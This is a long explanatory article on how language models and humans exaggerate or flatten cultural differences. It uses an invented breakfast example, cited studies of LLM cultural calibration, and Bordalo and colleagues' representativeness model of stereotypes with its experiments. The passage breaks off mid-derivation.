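# Does training on a culture's most distinctive traits teach language models to caricature it?

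## What counts as caricature, and how it can be measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text that cover some cultures more thoroughly than others. To fill the gaps, they often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, call fine-tuning on culture-specific data the "de facto recipe for building culture-aware models".

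"Culture-specific" data, though, can mean data that come from a culture or data that set it apart from others. A developer who searches for material on a country's culture is likely to find festivals, wedding customs and national dishes long before everyday habits such as eating bread and butter, because few people write about those habits as culture. People also tend to picture groups by the traits that distinguish them, and so overestimate how common those traits are. Testing whether choosing training data by distinctiveness produces the same exaggeration in a language model first requires a definition of exaggeration and a way to tell it from other ways of getting a culture wrong.

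### Breakfast in culture G

Take an invented culture, G, in which people eat one of three breakfasts.

| Breakfast | Share in G | Share elsewhere | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday breakfast, found everywhere | 70% | 78% | about 0.9 |
| Second common breakfast | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Emblematic dish | 10% | 2% | 5 |

A trait's base rate is the share of a group that actually has it, so the base rate of the emblematic dish in G is 10%. "Elsewhere" is the comparison group, the wider population that someone compares G with. The likelihood ratio is the base rate in G divided by the base rate elsewhere, here 10% over 2%, or 5. The economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues built a formal model of human stereotypes on this ratio.

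The most distinctive of the three breakfasts is also the rarest in G, so it is the worst guess at what someone from G ate this morning. It is still an excellent clue to where a stranger comes from, because in a room with equal numbers of people from G and from elsewhere, 83% of those who eat it come from G.

### How a model learns frequencies

At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose the training text describes a hundred breakfasts in G in their true proportions of 70%, 20% and 10%. The average loss is lowest, at 0.80, when the model assigns those same probabilities to the three breakfasts. A model that assigns 40%, 20% and 40% has an average loss of 1.05.

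Language models strongly tend to reproduce the frequencies in their training text, but with many exceptions. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) explains that, for a model flexible enough to represent any pattern, the best probability for a token after a given context is the fraction of that context's occurrences in the training text that are followed by that token. Izzo compared these fractions with the output of Pythia, a family of open models with public training text. In a sample of passages of different lengths and frequencies, the match was almost perfect for a fifth, and the rest formed a long tail of mismatches. The match generally improved with larger models and more training. The models had particular trouble with frequent contexts that have many different continuations, which plausibly include sentences about what people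 eat for breakfast.

A model is calibrated when the frequencies it states or produces match the real ones. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that is 80% confident on a set of images and should then be right on 80% of them. For culture G, a calibrated model puts the emblematic dish into about one breakfast in ten, or answers "10%" when someone asks for the share. The cross-entropy loss pushes a model towards calibration if the training data represent the task, a condition stated in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same loss, so it pushes the model towards whatever proportions the chosen data contain.

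Factors other than data can also disturb frequencies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have had only the first round of training on text, were well calibrated when answering questions. The reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an assistant systematically broke this calibration, and so did letting the model write out its reasoning before the answer. So when a commercial assistant overstates the emblematic dish, the selection of its cultural data is one of several possible causes.

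### Four errors

Exaggeration means showing a difference between groups as larger than it is, and compression means showing it as smaller. If 10% of people in G eat the emblematic dish and 2% of people elsewhere do, the real difference is 8 percentage points. A model that raises the figure for G to 30% and keeps the other at 2% exaggerates the difference to 28 points. A model that lowers the figure for G to 4% instead compresses the difference to 2 points.

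Both of these models correctly give the dish to a larger share of G than of the rest of the world. A third model could give it to 2% of G and 10% of everyone else, which would reverse the difference while keeping its size exactly right.

Homogenisation means showing the people within a group as more alike than they are. Suppose a model omits the second common breakfast and assigns everyone who eats it, in G and elsewhere, to the everyday one. G's distinctive dish still separates G from the rest by the correct 8 points, but the model gives the wrong breakfast for a fifth of G's population and so makes G look too uniform.

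A model that serves everybody the everyday breakfast makes two of these errors at once, because it makes the cultures too alike and each culture too uniform. Zhang and colleagues found something close to this after fine-tuning six models on answers from the World Values Survey, in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions. They used persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a member of a named group, such as "Imagine you are a Chinese female teacher". Their diversity score, the average dissimilarity between answers from different cultures, was 37.9 for people and below 11 for every fine-tuned model.

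That score alone cannot separate compression from homogenisation, because it compares individuals. A random person from G and a random person from elsewhere eat different breakfasts 41% of the time, although their cultures barely differ. Most of that dissimilarity is ordinary variety among people. Counting the different answer options used per question helps separate the two. People used 3.61 on average and the fine-tuned models used between about 1.1 and 1.7, which leaves the models little room to show differences between cultures or between individuals.

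Exaggeration and homogenisation can also occur together. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews comparisons between simulated and real participants, and finds that effects were larger on average in the simulations, while answers often varied less. Experimental effects are not necessarily differences between cultures, so the review shows that exaggeration and homogenisation can occur together more than it shows how models portray cultures.

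### The definition of caricature

Research on simulated people defines caricature fairly exactly. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), following Perkins (1975), says that a caricature must individuate its subject, making it recognisable by features that distinguish it from others, and must exaggerate those same features. Lynch (1927) adds that a caricature keeps some truth to its subject, so a complete distortion does not qualify. By this standard, the model that has 30% of G eating the emblematic dish produces a caricature. The model that reverses the direction and the one that gives everybody the same breakfast do not, however large their errors.

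Individuation alone is not a fault, because groups do differ. Cheng and colleagues note that opinions on some topics vary greatly with demographics, and that an answer may appropriately change with the persona. A perfectly calibrated model would include the emblematic dish in breakfasts from G five times as often as in breakfasts from elsewhere, and anyone who read enough of its output could tell which breakfasts came from G. A test that penalised recognisability itself would score models highest when they compressed the differences between groups.

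Exaggeration is harder to establish in free text because there is usually no survey showing how strongly a trait should appear. Cheng and colleagues compare a simulated person's text with the same model's output when the prompt names no persona, or no topic. This can show whether the persona is displacing the topic, but not how much identity would affect real group members' answers. Another partial check is to compare a model's answers with what group members say about themselves and what outsiders say about them. One such comparison in *This human study did not involve human subjects* found that persona answers were closer to the outsiders' expectations. For traits with known base rates, exaggeration can be judged more firmly against the size of the real difference.

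### Two measures

The first measure is the difference between groups in the model's output divided by the real difference between those groups. A value of 1 means the model reproduces the size of the difference correctly, a value above 1 means it exaggerates the difference, and a value between 0 and 1 means it compresses it. A negative value means the model gets the direction of the difference wrong.

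When there are many groups, there is no single difference to divide, so researchers compare the spread across groups. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios. For each scenario, they divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. Four recent models scored between 0.43 and 0.49, meaning their estimates varied less than half as much as the survey averages. This ratio can't be negative, so a model could score a perfect 1 even with the societies in the wrong order. Eriksson and colleagues therefore measure the pattern separately, using the correlation between estimates and survey averages.

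The second measure divides the spread the model shows within a group by the real spread. A ratio below 1 means the model homogenises the group, while a ratio above 1 means it shows the group as more varied than it is. For answers on a numerical scale, the standard deviation works as the measure of spread. For breakfasts, a convenient choice is the chance that two random members of the group have different breakfasts, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. In G that is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 46%.

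The next table applies both measures to the imaginary models above and to another model that gives the emblematic dish to 90% of G. Shares are listed in the order everyday, second, emblematic. The between-group ratio is for the emblematic dish.

| Error | Model's shares in G (%) | Model's shares elsewhere (%) | Between-group ratio | Within-group ratio in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 / 20 / 10 | 78 / 20 / 2 | 1 | 1 |
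| Exaggeration | 50 / 20 / 30 | 78 / 20 / 2 | 3.5 | 1.35 |
| Compression | 76 / 20 / 4 | 78 / 20 / 2 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Wrong direction | 78 / 20 / 2 | 70 / 20 / 10 | −1 | 0.76 |
| Homogenisation | 90 / 0 / 10 | 98 / 0 / 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Compression and homogenisation | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggeration and homogenisation | 10 / 0 / 90 | 78 / 20 / 2 | 11 | 0.39 |

Two of these models have the same within-group ratio, 0.39, but one reproduces the difference between cultures accurately and the other inflates it elevenfold. Plain exaggeration raises the within-group ratio to 1.35, because moving people from a common breakfast to a rare one makes G look more varied. The portrait becomes uniform as well as exaggerated only when the rare trait starts to crowd out the others.

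Psychologists studying people have also needed two measures. In *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, Judd, Park and colleagues (1995) asked Black and White American students what percentage of each group had various attributes. They used the difference between the estimates for stereotypic and counterstereotypic attributes to measure "perceived stereotypicality". They also asked the students to place the highest and lowest members of each group on each attribute, to measure "perceived dispersion". Earlier work had found that the two measures can be quite unrelated, at least under some conditions.

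Some current measures don't separate exaggerated differences between groups from reduced variation within them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models answer survey questions as people with given demographics, and calculated how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. They call the simulated population a caricature, but either effect could produce such a high percentage. If two equally large groups average 4 and 5 on a scale, each with a standard deviation of 2, membership explains 6% of the variation. That rises to 50% if the averages are four points apart and the standard deviations stay the same, or if the averages stay the same and the standard deviations shrink to 0.5.

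Chen and colleagues also report that the models inflate gaps between groups two- to fourfold. These gaps are differences in the share of each group at the high end of the scale, and they can grow even when the averages stay the same, if answers within each group vary less. If the answers in the example follow bell curves, this narrowing alone raises the gap in the share above 4.5 from 20 to 68 percentage points. For scales, it is safer to compare averages and report the spread alongside them.

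A model can also match a population as a whole while misrepresenting the groups within it. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) construct three groups with averages of 4, 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale and a standard deviation of 1.3, then three faulty models of them. The first gives every group the same answers. The second pushes the outer averages to 3.34 and 6.66 and cuts the standard deviations to between 0.44 and 0.81, so it both exaggerates the differences between groups and homogenises each group. The third swaps two of the groups. All three models reproduce the survey exactly when the groups are pooled.

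The within-group measure can also mislead, because repeated answers from one described person can't be expected to show the variety of many people. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit of simulated answers to a depression questionnaire, gave each model one fixed description of a person at a time, so it compares the models' averages with the population's but doesn't compare the spread. A fair test needs personas that vary as the real population does, or a prompt that asks for the whole distribution of answers. Asking for the distribution takes less work, but it tests the shares a model states for G, which may differ from the shares of each breakfast it produces when it writes as someone from G.

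## A formal model of how human stereotypes exaggerate

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people often judge probability by resemblance, a mental shortcut they named the representativeness heuristic. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) describes people who choose the outcome that best fits their impression of a case, with little or no regard for how common that outcome is. Their article *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) says such heuristics are economical and usually effective but lead to systematic errors.

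The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be representative. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the example of a representative summer day, which is warm and sunny. The paper also lists exceptions. The one that became the basis for the later theory of stereotypes is that an attribute can be representative of a class because it is "very diagnostic", meaning much more frequent in that class than in a relevant comparison class.

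They tested this with Hollywood actresses. Of 105 people, 65% said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. When a different group of 102 people judged which kind of actress was more numerous, 83% correctly chose the Democratic voters. The test shows that judgements of representativeness and frequency can differ, but it doesn't show that one distorts the other.

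Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, similarly distinguish the typical from the prototypical. New York is the prototype of an American city, but someone looking for a typical one would more likely pick Cincinnati. The prototypical Frenchwoman is probably a young, elegant Parisian, while the typical one is more likely to be middle-aged and from the provinces. They suggest that people rely on representativeness because it is easy to assess, because it often correlates with probability, and because people overestimate that correlation. In their view, most of the evidence supported the moderate claim that representativeness strongly influences judgements of probability without completely determining them.

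### From a ratio to a belief

In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) turned the moderate claim into a formula for beliefs about groups. They assume that a person has a group's true distribution of traits in memory but recalls some parts more easily than others. The traits that distinguish the group come to mind most easily, so the person gives them too much weight.

Bordalo and colleagues measure distinctiveness by the likelihood ratio, which can rank traits quite differently from the difference in shares. In culture G, the everyday breakfast and the emblematic dish both differ from the rest of the world by 8 percentage points, but only the emblematic dish has a high ratio, because 8 points is a much larger proportional change for something rare. They compare this to Weber's law in perception, under which people notice proportional rather than absolute changes.

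Each trait then receives a weight. The weight never falls as the trait's own ratio rises, and it never rises as the ratios of the other traits rise. Multiplying each true share by its weight gives numbers that no longer add up to 100%, so the last step divides each of them by their total:

believed share = (true share × weight) ÷ (sum of true share × weight over all traits)

Bordalo and colleagues call the resulting distribution the stereotype. Because the formula includes each trait's true share, a common trait still gets a larger share of the stereotype than a rare one with the same ratio. If all traits have the same ratio, all weights are equal and the stereotype matches the true distribution.

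They offer three rules for the weights:

- **Recall of the top-ranked traits.** The person remembers only the few traits with the highest ratios and gives the rest a probability of zero. The remembered traits keep their true proportions to one another.
- **Discounting by rank.** Each step down the ranking multiplies the weight by a constant between 0 and 1.
- **A power of the ratio.** The weight is the likelihood ratio raised to a power, θ (theta). With θ = 0 the belief is accurate, and a larger θ means a stronger distortion.

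With θ = 1, the three breakfasts in G get products of 0.63, 0.20 and 0.50, which add up to 1.33. The believed share of the emblematic dish is 0.50 ÷ 1.33, or about 38%, compared with its true share of 10%. The next table gives the results of all three rules. The between-group ratio is again for the emblematic dish.

| Weighting rule | Believed shares in G: everyday / second / emblematic (%) | Between-group ratio | Within-group ratio in G |
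|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (the truth) | 70 / 20 / 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Power, θ = 0.5 | 61 / 18 / 21 | 2.5 | 1.20 |
| Power, θ = 1 | 47 / 15 / 38 | 4.7 | 1.33 |
| Discounting by rank, factor 0.5 | 47 / 27 / 27 | 3.3 | 1.39 |
| Recall of the top two traits | 0 / 67 / 33 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Recall of the top trait alone | 0 / 0 / 100 | 12.5 | 0 |

All the unequal rules exaggerate the difference between G and the rest of the world, but the people of G look completely alike only when someone recalls just the top trait. The smoother rules make G look more varied than it is.

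The formula also distorts beliefs about G more than beliefs about people elsewhere. With θ = 1, the believed shares elsewhere are 81%, 19% and 0.4%, close to the true 78%, 20% and 2%. People elsewhere are stereotyped as eating the everyday breakfast, which most of them do. The formula can also create a small difference where there is none. The second breakfast is equally common in both places, but its believed share is 15% in G and 19% elsewhere, because the exaggerated share of the emblematic dish in G lowers the shares of the other breakfasts there.

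In a later paper, *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2021) argue that distinctive traits come to mind first because of interference in memory. Thinking of a group is less likely to bring back something that also occurs often in other groups. For example, thinking of G would be less likely to remind someone of a breakfast that people eat everywhere.

### When the picture is least accurate

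The best-known example in *Stereotypes* is the belief that people in Florida are elderly, which is wrong for about five in six of them. In the 2010 census figures that Bordalo and colleagues use, 17.4% of people in Florida were 65 or older, compared with 13.1% in the United States as a whole. Of the four age brackets, this one has the highest ratio of Florida's share to the national share, about 1.3, but it is also the smallest in Florida. The largest is 20 to 44, at 31.7%.

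Proposition 1 describes when this happens. If two groups rank their traits in the same order from most to least common, then in at least one of the groups the most common trait is not the most representative one. The proof takes only a few steps. Swapping the two groups turns every likelihood ratio upside down, so the most representative trait of one group is the least representative trait of the other. Groups with the same ranking share their most common trait, and that trait can't be at the top of both lists. For breakfast it tops the list elsewhere and comes last in G. (Two middle age brackets change places between Florida and the whole country, but the argument needs only the most common one to be the same.)

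The stereotype of one of the two groups can still be accurate. In a 2012 Gallup poll that Bordalo and colleagues discuss, 58% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats said that God created humans in their present form, while 5% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats said that humans evolved without God taking part. Most of the others in both parties believed that God guided evolution. Creationism is the most representative belief of Republicans, and a majority of them hold it. The most representative belief of Democrats is evolution without God, even though it is the least common of the three beliefs among them.

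Proposition 1 also covers the opposite case, in which the most common traits of one group are the least common in the other. Each group's most representative trait is then also its most common. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of Swedes as blond and Europeans as dark-haired, which they consider accurate because most people in each population have that hair color. Stereotypes of this kind still contain some error. For example, people think of American states as Democratic or Republican, although in most states each presidential candidate took between 40% and 60% of the vote in 2012.

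Comparing similar groups therefore tends to produce the worst stereotypes, but the effect depends on how the groups are similar. When they share a ranking of traits, the most representative trait is a poor guess about a group member. How far beliefs about shares go wrong also depends on the ratios and the weighting rule. For Florida, the power rule with θ = 1 raises the believed share of people over 65 only from 17% to 23%, and θ must be about 5 to raise it above half. The emblematic dish needs a much smaller θ because its ratio is 5 rather than 1.3. The groups most vulnerable to exaggeration are alike in nearly everything but differ several-fold in something rare.

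### Exaggerated averages and exaggerated variety

Propositions 2 and 3 are about traits on a numerical scale, such as age, income or agreement with a statement. When the likelihood ratio rises steadily along the scale, higher values are more distinctive of group G. Under Proposition 2, people in that case overestimate G's average and underestimate the comparison group's. They are right about which group's average is higher but overstate the difference, which is why psychologists speak of a kernel of truth in stereotypes.

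Bordalo and colleagues apply this to scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admission test. In 2013, men averaged 531 points and women 499, and men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. High scores are therefore representative of men, although the two distributions overlap almost entirely. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the power rule with θ = 1 would move the believed averages to 563 for men and 467 for women. The believed gap would be 96 points instead of 32, but each curve would keep its width. Recalling only the most representative scores would also narrow the curves, so the same idea can produce exaggeration with or without homogenisation.

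Bordalo and colleagues show that when two groups differ only slightly, a smooth weighting rule moves each group's believed average away from the other's by approximately a constant, κ (kappa), times the true difference. Because both averages move, the believed difference is about 1 + 2κ times the true one. For the power rule, κ equals θ. The same approximation works for shares. In Florida, θ = 1 turns the real difference of 4.3 percentage points in the share of people over 65 into a believed difference of about 12.9 points, almost exactly three times as large.

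Proposition 3 covers groups that have the same average but different amounts of variety. Suppose that the answers to a three-point question split 30/40/30 in one group and 20/60/20 in another. Extreme answers are representative of the first group and the middle answer of the second. With θ = 1, the believed splits are roughly 39/23/39 and 11/77/11. Both averages remain correct, but the varied group now looks more varied than it is and the uniform group more uniform. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that Americans may see immigrants this way, as either unskilled or very skilled. Psychologists have commonly described stereotypes as reducing the variety people see within a group, but the model predicts the opposite for the more varied group.

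Because the propositions hold for nearly any weighting rule with the properties above, they predict the direction of an error but not its size. The value of θ has to come from data.

### The choice of comparison group

In this model, a group's stereotype depends on which group it is compared with, because every ratio needs a second group. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, a small minority but a larger share than in most other populations, so the Irish seem red-haired compared with Europeans in general. When the comparison is with the Scots, who also have many redheads, Bordalo and colleagues expect the stereotype to be "Catholic", because those two populations differ most in religion.

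They treat hair colour and religion as independent, so the likelihood ratio for a combination of traits, such as a red-haired Catholic, is the ratio for red hair multiplied by the ratio for Catholicism. For simplicity, they assume that Catholics are equally common in Ireland and in Europe, so the ratio for religion is 1 and doesn't affect the ranking. When the Irish are compared with the Scots instead, the ratio for hair is 1 and only religion affects the ranking.

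The same thing can happen in the breakfast example. Suppose G is compared with a neighbour where 85% of people eat the everyday breakfast, 5% the second and 10% the emblematic dish. The emblematic dish then has a ratio of 1 and the second breakfast a ratio of 4. With θ = 1, the believed share of the emblematic dish in G falls from 38% to 7%, below its true value, and the believed share of the second breakfast rises from 15% to 54%, even though people in G eat the same breakfasts as before.

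A stereotype can also persist after the behaviour it describes becomes much rarer. If the emblematic dish fell to 1% in G and to 0.2% elsewhere, its ratio would still be 5. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2014), an earlier working paper with the same title, argues that a general fall in crime need not remove a group's reputation for it if the group's rate is still higher than others'. A fall within that group alone would weaken the association.

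The experiments in the next section test this dependence by changing only the comparison group. *Seeing What Is Representative* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2023) found a related bias in how people interpret new information about individuals. That bias disappeared when participants could not contrast the groups.

### A different mistake from reversing a probability

Bordalo and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that people overestimate the number of redheads in Ireland because they confuse how likely an Irish person is to have red hair with how likely a red-haired person is to be Irish. This confusion, they reply, would often lead to underestimates instead. The Irish are a tiny part of the world's population, so a randomly chosen redhead is very unlikely to be Irish. Anyone who gave that probability as the share of redheads in Ireland would underestimate it.

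The size of the group affects the answer to the reversed question but not the likelihood ratio. In a room with equal numbers of people from G and elsewhere, most of those who eat the emblematic dish come from G. If G made up only 1% of the world's population, about 5% of the people who eat the dish would come from G, which is half the true share of people in G who eat it. The likelihood ratio would still be 5, and the model would still predict an overestimate.

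Bordalo and colleagues' own explanation draws on what Kahneman and Tversky called attribute substitution. People understand that the question is how common each hair colour is among the Irish, but they think of the answer to an easier question, which hair colour distinguishes the Irish, and anchor their estimate on it. This explanation also fits the researchers' claim that people overestimate the average age of Floridians, because an average has no reversed probability that people could confuse it with.

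The model also offers an explanation for base rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. Suppose a disease affects 5% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Slightly under half of those who test positive are ill, but illness is about 88 times as common among them as among those who test negative. Even with θ = 0.5, people in the model believe the chance of illness after a positive test is over 92%.

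### Rival explanations

Economists following Phelps (1972) and Arrow (1973) treat stereotypes as rational inference. An employer who knows little about an applicant can do no better than rely on the average for the applicant's group. This approach works best where stereotypes are roughly right, as with the belief that the Dutch are tall, and it doesn't assume that anyone reasons badly. In Arrow's version, discrimination can also change a group's actual characteristics, so a belief may help to bring about the facts that support it. The approach has trouble explaining beliefs that stay wrong in a predictable direction, like those about Florida. The power rule with θ = 0 gives exactly the rational belief, so the two models disagree only about whether θ is above zero.

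Mullainathan (2002) and Fryer and Jackson (2008) instead start from coarse mental categories, which reduce a group to its most likely traits. This is a sensible way to save effort, since someone who remembers only the most common breakfast in G guesses right 70% of the time, compared with 10% for someone who remembers only the most representative one. The two approaches agree about the blond Swedes but disagree completely about breakfast. Someone who remembers only the most common trait would assume that people in G and elsewhere all eat the same everyday breakfast, which is compression and homogenisation. Such categories lose detail, but as Bordalo and colleagues point out, they don't systematically inflate rare traits or change with the comparison group.

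Bordalo and colleagues suggest that people with limited memory may keep the less useful trait because it helps them notice change, though they don't prove that doing so is optimal. If extreme outcomes become more frequent while the most common outcome stays the same, a person who remembers only the most common outcome detects nothing. The argument is plausible for someone watching a changing environment, but weaker as a defence of estimates about a fairly stable population. Their comparison of representativeness and likelihood in political surveys is better evidence for representativeness.

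A third tradition explains stereotypes through prejudice and power. Adorno and colleagues (1950) traced stereotypes to the prejudices of those who hold them. Later work by Glaeser (2005) and Steele (2010) considers why false and derogatory beliefs about mistreated groups persist, perhaps because they suit groups in power. This approach can explain beliefs with no basis in fact, and why the same groups face bad stereotypes for generations. Bordalo and colleagues object that many stereotypes are accurate or flattering, and that stereotypes change. For example, Americans stereotyped Jews as religious and uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as high achievers at the start of the twenty-first.

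These objections show that hostility can't explain every stereotype, but they don't rule it out where a stereotype is false and hostile. The formula starts from true shares, so it cannot represent a belief that someone spreads because it is useful. It does show that a damaging belief can arise without malice. In 2010, 27.4% of Black Americans and 9.9% of white Americans were poor, according to figures in the 2014 working paper. A person who recalls only the most representative condition of each group thinks of Black Americans as poor and white Americans as not poor, although most people in both groups were not poor. The model does not explain why the poverty rates differ, and it predicts no general difference between how people see their own group and how they see others. The 2014 paper suggests that such a difference could arise if people knew less about other groups.

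### What the model takes as given

Computing a ratio requires first deciding what the traits are. A survey question with fixed answers defines the traits, but an open question doesn't. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of guessing a Democratic voter's occupation, which could be teacher, university teacher or professor of comparative literature. They acknowledge that they have no theory of which traits come to mind, and add that the choice of traits matters less under smooth weighting than when people recall only the top few.

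This is true if finer categories have similar ratios, but not in general. Suppose the emblematic dish has a festival version, which 1% of people in G and 0.01% of people elsewhere eat for breakfast. Counted separately, the festival version has a ratio of 100. With θ = 1, its believed share is 45%, and the two versions together reach 63%, compared with 38% when they count as one dish. A finer list of traits can therefore make the predicted exaggeration much worse, even though what people eat hasn't changed.

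The choice of comparison group raises a similar difficulty. The context often supplies a comparison group, such as the rest of the United States for Floridians. When it doesn't, Bordalo and colleagues use everyone else in the natural population. But some groups have more than one natural comparison. In the 2014 paper's example, college athletes may seem poor students compared with other students, and not very strong compared with professional athletes. Unless researchers can independently establish which comparison people have in mind, they could explain many stereotypes after the fact by picking a comparison group that fits.

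Besides representativeness, a trait can come to mind because it is common, recent or frequently repeated, an effect that Kahneman and Tversky called availability. The 2014 paper suggests that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, an American thinking of Arabs might have recalled terrorists more easily than Bedouins. The likelihood ratio would favour Bedouins, because all Bedouins are Arabs and there are vastly more Bedouins than terrorists among Arabs, so news coverage better explains why terrorists would be easier to recall.

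An appendix to *Stereotypes* accounts for how common a trait is by adding a constant, k, to the comparison group's share before dividing. When k is zero, only the likelihood ratio matters, and as k grows, the ranking approaches one based on how common each trait is. In the breakfast example, the emblematic dish is the easiest to recall when k is below about 0.11, and the everyday breakfast is the easiest when k is above that. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the formula can also capture some of the effect of repetition, if people count several reports of one event as separate observations. They call this a crude measure of availability. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2021) later derives both availability and representativeness from a model of how memory works.

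## Experiments and surveys on human stereotypes

Bordalo and colleagues tested whether stereotypes depend on the comparison group. They used cartoon children in coloured T-shirts so that no history or prejudice could affect the answers.

### T-shirts, trucks and ice cream

Each of the 301 participants saw 25 girls next to 25 boys for 15 seconds, which was enough time to notice differences between the groups but not to memorise them. Thirteen girls wore purple and twelve wore green. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colours, while the others saw boys in purple and blue, so that only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. After a few unrelated questions, participants named the most common colour in each group and estimated the numbers, and they were paid for correct answers. The colours' roles varied between participants, so a liking for green could not explain the results.

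Participants named the rarer colour as the most common in 35% of cases when the boys and girls matched, and in 46% when the rarer colour was distinctive. When the groups matched, participants thought they had seen 0.54 more shirts in the more common colour than in the rarer one, when the true difference was 1. When the rarer colour was distinctive, they thought they had seen 0.72 fewer shirts in the more common colour than in the rarer one.

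This change is small for such a strong contrast. No boy in the second version wore green, so the likelihood ratio of green was infinite. Under the power rule, any θ above zero would make people believe that every girl wore green. Discounting by rank fits better. If the estimates for a group add up to 25, a discount factor of about 0.9 per rank, much milder than the 0.5 in the breakfast example, produces the observed change. Because the experiment involved a near tie, 13 against 12, it shows that distinctiveness can change a close judgement, but not that it can make a 10% trait look like a 38% one.

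Bordalo and colleagues ran six experiments of this general kind, with more than 1,000 participants. In four of them, the predicted mistake was to name a rarer type as the most common. In the other two, which used rectangles and ice cream cones, the predicted mistake was to think that a group with a few distinctively tall members was taller on average, when it was slightly shorter.

| Experiment | Setting | Participants | Mistakes without a distinctive type | Mistakes with one |
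|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 shapes per group | Online | 217 | 7% | 13% |
| 25 shapes per group | Online | 100 | 18% | 24% |
| 25 shapes per group | Laboratory | 66 | 33% | 27% |
| Cars and trucks | Online | 57 | 22% | 40% |
| T-shirts | Both | 301 | 35% | 46% |
| Rectangles | Online | 113 | 40% | 60% |
| Rectangles | Laboratory | 66 | 46% | 36% |
| Ice cream | Online | 65 | 34% | 67% |
| Ice cream | Laboratory | 56 | 45% | 36% |
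| Ice cream, with a decoy task | Laboratory | 101 | 51% | 56% |

Pooling the first four experiments gives an increase of 9.3 percentage points, which chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.002). Pooling the last two gives the same increase, but with much weaker statistical support (p = 0.062). In those two, the result rose by 25 points among online participants and fell by 3 points among laboratory participants. The distinctive tall members also did not make participants more willing to bet on their group.

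The researchers suggest reasons for the failures. In the laboratory version with shapes, participants took loose paper cut-outs from an envelope, which may have obscured the groups. With the ice cream, laboratory participants may have suspected a trick question, so the researchers added a decoy task about risk. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results, and they kept changing the design as they went. The T-shirt experiment, the last of the first four, was the cleanest. Its effect was clear in the laboratory as well as in the combined sample, so it is better evidence than the pooled figure for the rectangles and ice cream.

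In a later experiment by Esponda and colleagues, participants did not have to remember what the groups were like. They estimated a number between 1 and 100 assigned to a fictitious member of a green or an orange group. The green group averaged 40 and the orange group 60, and participants could see both distributions on the screen. They learned which group the person belonged to, then saw the person's number displayed as dots for a split second. Their estimates were too high for orange members and too low for green ones, even after dozens of rounds.

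In the model that Esponda and colleagues built for this bias, a member's group changes how numerous their dots seem. The shift equals θ times the difference between the group averages times the share of the total variance that comes from unclear perception. If unclear perception contributes half the variance and θ is 0.5, an orange member seems to have 5 more dots than they do. The bias disappeared among participants who judged only one group and, with experience, among those who saw the dots before learning the group. These results are stronger evidence that contrast matters than the mixed results with rectangles and ice cream, although they concern judgements of individuals rather than beliefs about how common a trait is.

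### Beliefs about liberals and conservatives

To study real groups, Bordalo and colleagues used surveys of American politics that record both people's opinions and their beliefs about other people's opinions. In the first, from Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered 45 moral questions on a six-point scale. For each question, some participants gave their own position, some guessed a typical liberal's and some guessed a typical conservative's. The second, the American National Election Survey, had more than 20,000 respondents between 1964 and 2012. It covers ten issues, such as government spending and the place of women in society, on a seven-point scale. Counting each issue separately in each year gives 66 cases.

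In 109 of the 111 cases, the believed difference between the two sides was larger than the real one. It was larger by an average of 0.62 scale points across all cases, 0.66 for the moral questions and 0.59 for the election surveys.

The size of the error varied with the question. For the statement "It can never be right to kill a human being", strong disagreement was both conservatives' most common answer and their most representative one, and people placed the typical conservative only 0.09 points from the true average. Another question was how relevant it is to a moral judgement whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. Conservatives' most representative answers were "slightly relevant" and "not at all relevant", but neither was their most common answer. People underestimated how much conservatives care by 1.06 points.

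If people exaggerate by contrast, beliefs about conservatives should depend on what liberals actually think. For small differences between groups, the model gives:

believed average of G = (1 + γ) × true average of G − γ × true average of the other group

The constant γ (gamma) is the same as κ in the previous section. Swapping the groups gives the matching formula for the other group:

believed average of the other group = (1 + γ) × true average of the other group − γ × true average of G

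Subtracting the second line from the first leaves G's true average with a coefficient of 1 + γ + γ, and the other group's with the same coefficient and a minus sign. Therefore:

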